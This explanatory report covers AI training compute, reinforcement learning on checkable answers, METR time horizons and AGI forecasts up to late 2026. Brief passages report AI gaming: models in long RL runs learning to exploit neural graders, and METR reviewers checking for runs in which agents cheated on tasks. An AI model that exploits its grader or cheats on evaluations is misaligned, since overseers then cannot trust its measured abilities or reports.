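On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Companies rarely disclose this kind of information about their compute.

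That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025, and no more than five times the estimate for GPT-4. If training runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4 onwards, a leading model in mid-2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 40 times McCandlish's limit. Here is how the earlier calculation changes for a Claude model right at the limit, still assuming that methods improve threefold a year:

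| From GPT-4 to | More compute | Better methods | Compute's share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 25 times | 13 times | 56% |
| A Claude model at 10²⁶ FLOP, June 2026 | 5 times | 36 times | 31% |

For Claude models well below the limit, compute's share would be smaller still. Kaplan similarly writes in his post, as reported by 机器之心, that algorithms have improved fast enough to account for most of the growth in ability. He adds that total training compute is now much less informative about a model than its loss is, and he thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

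But the disclosure has large gaps. "Most" allows for exceptions, which are most likely the largest and most capable models. McCandlish's statement, as reported, does not identify which models are above or below the line or give exact figures. It covers released models, not the stronger ones that Anthropic was using internally. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because California's and New York's AI laws use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and since June the company had been calling for a limit of 10²⁵ for large developers.

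The figures for single training runs also leave out much of the compute behind a model. Kaplan stresses that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model isn't included in the smaller one's total. If a company runs a thousand experiments to find a better training method, the resulting saving looks like progress in methods, even though the experiments themselves used compute.

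### Was it "simply scaling up"?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known argument that scaling was no longer enough. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies had seen scaling as a low-risk investment, he said, because they knew that more compute and data would give a better model. But the available text was finite and the scale was already very large. He thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything, so the field was returning to research, this time with big computers.

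Evidence soon emerged against the simplest version of this view, that pretraining was exhausted. Google said in the same month that better pretraining had contributed to Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-5.2 in December. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's statement surprised people who thought companies had largely used up the gains from pretraining. OpenAI's loss then fell faster in 2026 than at any time since GPT-4. Raschka, who had argued since 2025 that pretraining was "boring" but had not plateaued, took the record as confirmation.

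Sutskever's actual claim holds up better, because it was about what companies would get from scale alone. A falling loss can't refute it when nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the fall came from larger runs. gw's account involves both two years of research and a lot of unused compute. Anthropic's disclosure is closer to what Sutskever described, with better methods contributing more than larger runs, on very big computers.

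Kirk and Krueger allowed for "a few tweaks" to current approaches. That was about right for the kind of change in pretraining, since the leading models still learn by predicting the next token of a huge body of text, but it greatly understated the size of the gains. At a threefold improvement each year, better methods made each FLOP about 140 times as effective between June 2022 and December 2026. Even if no single invention was dramatic, their combined effect could rival everything that companies gained by training on more chips.

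This mostly supports the projected date of AGI, because a forecast based only on compute would have predicted slower progress. But progress in methods depends partly on compute. If the growth of compute slows around 2030, companies will run fewer experiments than they otherwise would, and methods that work better at larger scales will gain value more slowly. A forecast that assumes compute will level off while methods keep improving threefold a year is therefore probably too optimistic about the last years of the 2027–2032 window.

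## Scaling reinforcement learning and reasoning time

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, and since 2024 models have learned a great deal at that stage. Companies have scaled up reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer. The scaling laws behind the 2022 projection do not include either kind of scaling.

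### Learning from checkable answers

DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic and wrote 16 answers to each. A template asked for the reasoning first and the final answer afterwards.
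2. A program scored the answers. It compared a mathematical result with the known solution, or ran code against a set of tests. Answers also earned a reward for following the template.
3. The program compared each answer's score *r* with those of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. Training made the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. It limited how far the model could move in one step and penalised drifting from a recent copy.

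If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL of this kind therefore depends on pretraining. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts, while one that solves it 0.01% of the time has a chance of about 0.2%.

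R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, although the training didn't reward length, and the model began checking its work and trying other approaches when one failed.

The run produced about 5.3 million answers. If each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, the feedback on correctness totals less than a megabyte. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from scratch with so little information, which suggests that it mostly learned during RL to use what it had learned in pretraining.

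Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning (RL) teaches models new reasoning strategies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers before and after RL on 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the model's answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have found some of those strategies with more attempts.

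DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade answers to the reasoning tasks, because models in long RL runs learn to exploit such graders. This restricts the method to tasks whose answers a fixed rule can check. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek added further rounds of fine-tuning and RL to make R1.

### Spending more computation on a question

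A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether the question is hard or easy. It can apply more computation to a hard question by writing more tokens, each of which can build on the intermediate results already written. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly 50 times as much computation as writing a 200-token answer.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, contained two charts of AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose with the compute used for RL in one chart, and with the time the model spent thinking about each question in the other. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* interprets the second chart as showing that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If so, each tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of percentage points until the score nears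 100%.

The gains over GPT-4o differed a lot between subjects. These are scores for a single attempt, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 72% |
| Graduate-level physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 82% |
| Graduate-level chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 41% |
| Graduate-level biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 20% |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 88.0 | 90.8 | 23% |

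The improvement was largest in mathematics and physics, probably because working through a calculation helps more there than in subjects that depend on recalling facts. On some writing tasks, people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them did not prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

A model could also use more computation by attempting each problem many times. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The second gain was about as large as the first but took about 16 times as many attempts.

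### Curves for reinforcement learning

In 2024 nobody outside the companies could predict what a larger RL run would achieve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and regularly measured the share of attempts at those problems that succeeded. This pass rate, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

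$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, and *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and its predictions for the next 50,000 were close to the actual results.

Gains run out sooner on this curve than under a pretraining law. *B* was about 2 for the best recipe in shorter runs. With that value, a run achieves half of its possible gain at *C*ₘᵢ𝒹, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times. After that, any substantial improvement requires raising the ceiling.

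Some changes raised the performance ceiling. With one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning, larger batches and a larger model also helped, and the larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Other popular adjustments only made the model approach the same ceiling faster. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so a company that relied on small experiments could choose the wrong method.

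Gains from RL look more open-ended in later results. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a 2026 model whose scores kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of RL compute over thousands of steps. The model started RL without seeing any examples of written-out reasoning, and its pretraining data included no text that Microsoft had generated with language models. It reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

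MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Microsoft trained it on about 34 trillion tokens before RL. By the 6*ND* rule, that took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a third of the estimate for GPT-4. The comparison leaves out RL compute and three years of improvements in pretraining methods, but it shows how far scores on checkable problems can rise without a record-size pretraining run.

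A trend that looks straight on such a chart may still have a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and found the two fits almost indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning.

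Researchers trained two models from different families on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Improvement in subjects with checkable answers therefore does not reliably carry over to other tasks, which matters for projections about general intelligence.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

When Jared Kaplan argued in December 2026 against limiting AI by pretraining loss, he compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives the figures:

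| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the other models, yet scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had different scores (130, 132.9 and 140.5), even though all three had a loss of about 0.279.

A forecast based on loss alone would have put o3's score almost two years too late. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a model would need a loss of about 0.842 to match o3's score. OpenAI's loss was falling by roughly 0.022 a year before 2026, so a forecaster would have expected a model to match o3 in early 2027, nearly three years after GPT-4o. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Two models are too few to establish a reliable trend, but a moderate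 error in the slope wouldn't account for a difference this large.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from RL, because the reasoning models also used more computation to answer each test question, though an ordinary model could not have used it nearly as well. The scores probably also overstate the gain in general ability. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which progress has accelerated, including its own ECI, are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which are natural targets for RL.

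Pretraining still matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied RL on puzzles. Among models given the same amount of RL, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher final score. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

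Loss therefore helps predict what a given amount of RL will achieve, but not how much RL a company will use. Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). When companies are scaling up RL, a date for transformative AI based only on falling loss will tend to be too late. Correcting it would require a second curve for RL at the scale of the leading models, but the published RL curves come from much smaller runs.

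### Can the first jump happen again?

Toby Ord, who also questioned OpenAI's loss curve, thinks RL will be a poor replacement for pretraining as a source of progress. His *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts RL with pretraining, which OpenAI increased a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. A model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may generate thousands of tokens and learn only from whether the final answer was right.

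Ord also compared the slopes in OpenAI's two o1 charts. On his reading, accuracy rose about half as much for each tenfold increase in RL as for each tenfold increase in thinking time. An improvement that takes 100 times as much thinking would then take 10,000 times as much RL. He concludes that RL's main benefit is to let models make productive use of longer reasoning, with only a modest gain at any fixed length. Companies pay for training once but for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

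He also argues that scaling RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started so small. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute would raise the total by only a third. A second tenfold increase would then multiply the total by 3.5, and a third tenfold increase would multiply it by about eight. From o1 to o3, OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold in well under a year. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expects such growth to slow to the rate for training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. At that rate, each further tenfold increase would take 20 months.

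This part of the argument is arithmetic and hard to dispute, but it is less clear that progress must slow down as a result. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had brought a one-off jump in ability, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. But the data cover a period when RL was still cheap to expand, so they can't show how fast models will improve once expanding it becomes expensive.

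The amount of RL needed for a given gain also varies. Khatri and colleagues found training methods that use compute more efficiently, and their larger model needed much less RL than their smaller one. OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, so its RL may now achieve more per FLOP than it did for o1.

The dispute over thinking time depends on what people count as expensive. METR measures AI by time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Longer tasks cost more to run, but if a model's horizon and its cost per task both double, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. A reader of a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. The post concludes that most recent progress probably hasn't come from unsustainable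 inference scaling, and Redwood has since examined costs on METR's tasks in more detail.

Ord has pointed out that the hourly cost of running some models is approaching that of a human worker. AI could therefore become able to do a job before anyone would pay for it to do so. If the first AI able to replace a researcher cost 100 times as much as the researcher, and the price of a given ability fell tenfold each year, the AI would cost the same as the researcher after two years. Such a delay matters for definitions of AGI that require machines to work more cheaply than people, as those in the researcher surveys do, but not for definitions based on ability alone.

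### Does this still count as the approach of 2022?

In 2022, companies were already using RL to make language models follow instructions, and researchers knew that large models did better at mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. Someone who had expected "a few tweaks" could reasonably count combining these methods as one of them.

The amount of RL is harder to fit into the projection, which assumed that most training would remain offline. R1-Zero would have needed about 27 times as much RL compute to match its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues report that xAI increased RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 by an amount similar to OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3, so leading models may have come close to using equal compute for RL and pretraining in 2025. According to 机器之心, Anthropic now runs thousands of RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules in which its models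 train. No leading company appears to have published RL's share of compute for a 2026 model.

The best share of compute to use for RL may grow with the total compute budget. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to large language models, but the reason for the increase might. Extra pretraining brought diminishing returns, so beyond a certain point additional compute was more useful in RL.

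Even a small share of compute can have a large effect, as the scores of GPT-4o and o3 show. By that measure, the projection was already wrong about how models would gain many of their new abilities. But RL on mathematics problems is still only partly online, because the model writes its own answers while the questions come from a fixed collection and the only feedback is a score. In agentic training, a model can run a command and choose its next action based on the result. This departs much further from the offline training that worried Kirk and Krueger, although it may not be enough to remove causal confusion.

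## How close AI was to the projected threshold in late 2026

To judge how close AI is to AGI, researchers have to give models work that people do and compare the results, because neither loss curves nor reinforcement learning curves show where human-level performance is. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon for this comparison.

### Timing tasks by how long people take

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

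1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated.
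3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β).

That factor can be large. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over an hour for 80%. The ratio between them is about 14, which makes β about 0.53. On the same curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about three minutes or less. These figures are approximate, because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting the next month. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require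 many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of about four months for models released since 2024. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's November update and, citing The Information, a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra.

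| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours |

These estimates come from different versions of the test, so small differences between them don't mean much. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra the horizon doubled about 14 times in 76 months, or once every five and a half months.

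### Running out of hard tasks

METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

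In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one judgement task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

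METR itself warns against reading too much into a time horizon:

- It measures how hard a task is. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.
- The people who set the times had little background on each task, like a new hire. Someone who knows the project would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.
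- A 50% success rate is an average over quite different tasks. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.
- A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.
- The tasks have clear instructions and a program can check the answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result.

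METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an AI with a horizon of a working week in software might have a horizon of a few minutes in another job.

### From a horizon to a date

To extrapolate the trend, a forecaster chooses the horizon *H* that would count as the threshold and a doubling time *d*. From a present horizon of *h*, the wait is

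$$\text{wait}=d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

These are the dates if the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours:

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| One year | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Ten years | spring 2029 | end of 2031 |
| Forty years, a whole career | end of 2029 | early 2033 |

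All but one of these dates fall before the window closes in mid-2032, and one falls before it opens. If the 80% horizon stays 14 times shorter than the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds nearly four doublings. That delays each date by more than a year at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one.

Forecasters often change these assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the coding threshold from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the shorter horizon requirement alone moves the projected date about six months earlier.

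His group sees serious weaknesses in the method. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or even whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up, and the projected date can change a great deal depending on which assumption is used.

The group now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

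The required uplift is easier to guess than a required horizon, but the present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. With everything else unchanged, a present uplift of 1.1 moves the date to autumn 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

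### A steady rise on an arbitrary scale

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. It dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%, while growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October of that year. The trend since then would predict a score of about 165 for September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also reached 166 by October.

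The ECI rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, though both describe much the same models. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about four ECI points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so such a chart cannot show whether AI is "really" improving exponentially. The ECI's straight line is a good reason to expect a score of about 180 in September 2027, but Epoch AI has not said what score would count as AGI.

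### Signs that AI is close

In mathematics, AI has solved problems that defeated the best human experts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He guided the approach and Claude did much of the rest, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

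Three days after the release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Earlier that month, a startup's research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had since worked through that proof and understood it.

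Time horizons can't measure such results, because nobody knows how long a person would take to find a proof that no person had found. In mathematics, AI has passed the level that most definitions of AGI require. But a computer can check a Lean proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to RL.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

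The odds of success therefore rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. Another year of similar growth would take the score to about 95%. Nobody has shown that the score follows this pattern, and the last doubling came with a single new model, so the 95% figure is a guess about what fast progress would look like.

AI is also doing a growing share of AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

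In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers would have to become for this to happen. If compute growth doesn't speed up, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to become more productive by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

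An uplift of ten means researchers do ten days' work in one, which is more than ten extra colleagues could achieve. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. Although she works at METR, she had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its report. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already crossed that threshold.

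Another clue is Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues in one of METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents more than double a researcher's output. The gain in output is much smaller than the gain in code because code is only part of the work and people write more of it when it takes less effort.

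### Signs that it is still some way off

Fable 5.2's work was still worse than the professional's on 59% of Remote Labor Index projects. Freelance projects are also an easier test than most jobs, because the client has already decided what needs doing.

Epoch AI's researchers tested whether AI could do their own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from their jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch AI tested two newer models and four others, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led on benchmarks, with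 the highest ECI scores at the time.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores rise faster than economic effects. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with humans. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

The writer Ramez Naam quantifies this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. He estimates that the best models of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, so much of the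 larger gap comes from comparing different models.

Company staff bring their own background knowledge and judge whether a result is useful, while METR's tasks need little context and are scored automatically. Given METR's warnings, one would expect a large gap. METR reported in another note that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

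Critics have also told Naam that some tasks in the company data may be impossible. If 15% were, perhaps because necessary information doesn't exist, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% reliability overall. On a curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, that alone would make the measured 80% horizon about 14 times shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, even a model that completed all the others would have no 80% horizon.

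If horizons on real work double as quickly as METR's, the 33-fold gap is a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent rate. More importantly, Naam claims that they don't double as quickly, because he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but the companies could by publishing more.

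The wider economy has changed little so far. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that reflects spending on AI rather than what AI can do. Productivity statistics lag behind AI's abilities because companies need time to adopt a new tool, and the models that did best on the Remote Labor Index were only weeks or months old when Furman wrote.

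### What forecasters expect now

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project gave these dates for the coding threshold, when a leading AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
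| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They used the same model, so the spread comes from their own judgement about its inputs and how far to trust it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts sharply in November because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they think it likely that 2027 will bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

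Several of their simpler methods point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods extrapolate measures such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, or the speed-up that staff report. Their full model gives February 2027 if it has to match a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which is how they read METR's estimate. But these methods all depend heavily on evidence about one company, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it looks.

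Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The forecasters concluded that their model's projections had been too slow. A surprise of that size is also some reason to doubt the measurement, especially since the low end of METR's range was 1.3 and outsiders can't see the main evidence.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. However, the speed-up they infer from METR's report is five months ahead of the scenario.

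Tom Davidson's 2023 model put full automation of cognitive work around 2040, but he now expects it considerably sooner. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he treats the timing of full automation as a separate question from whether progress will then explode. He argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit research, but that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

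Kwa made a more cautious forecast in February. Using a simpler, eight-parameter model based on the AI Futures model, Kwa predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, close to the end of the window. Kwa published this forecast nine months before METR's estimate for Anthropic, so new inputs might well give an earlier date.

Broader groups of experts gave later dates for a 50% chance of reaching their thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. Both groups answered before the mathematical proofs and the Remote Labor Index results of late 2026. The researchers' threshold also includes physical work, while the AI Futures Project's covers only white-collar work.

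In a survey for the 2025 report *Future of AI Research*, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. They could still have expected AGI soon by other means. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counted as a current approach, since reasoning models trained with large amounts of RL were only months old. Even so, the survey is good evidence that the belief Kirk and Krueger described in 2022 never became the majority view among AI researchers.

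Among people who forecast AI in detail, the change since 2022 is much larger. In 2022, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2040. In November 2026, she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This wasn't a new median forecast, but in 2022 there was no such trend to extrapolate.

### Which thresholds are within reach?

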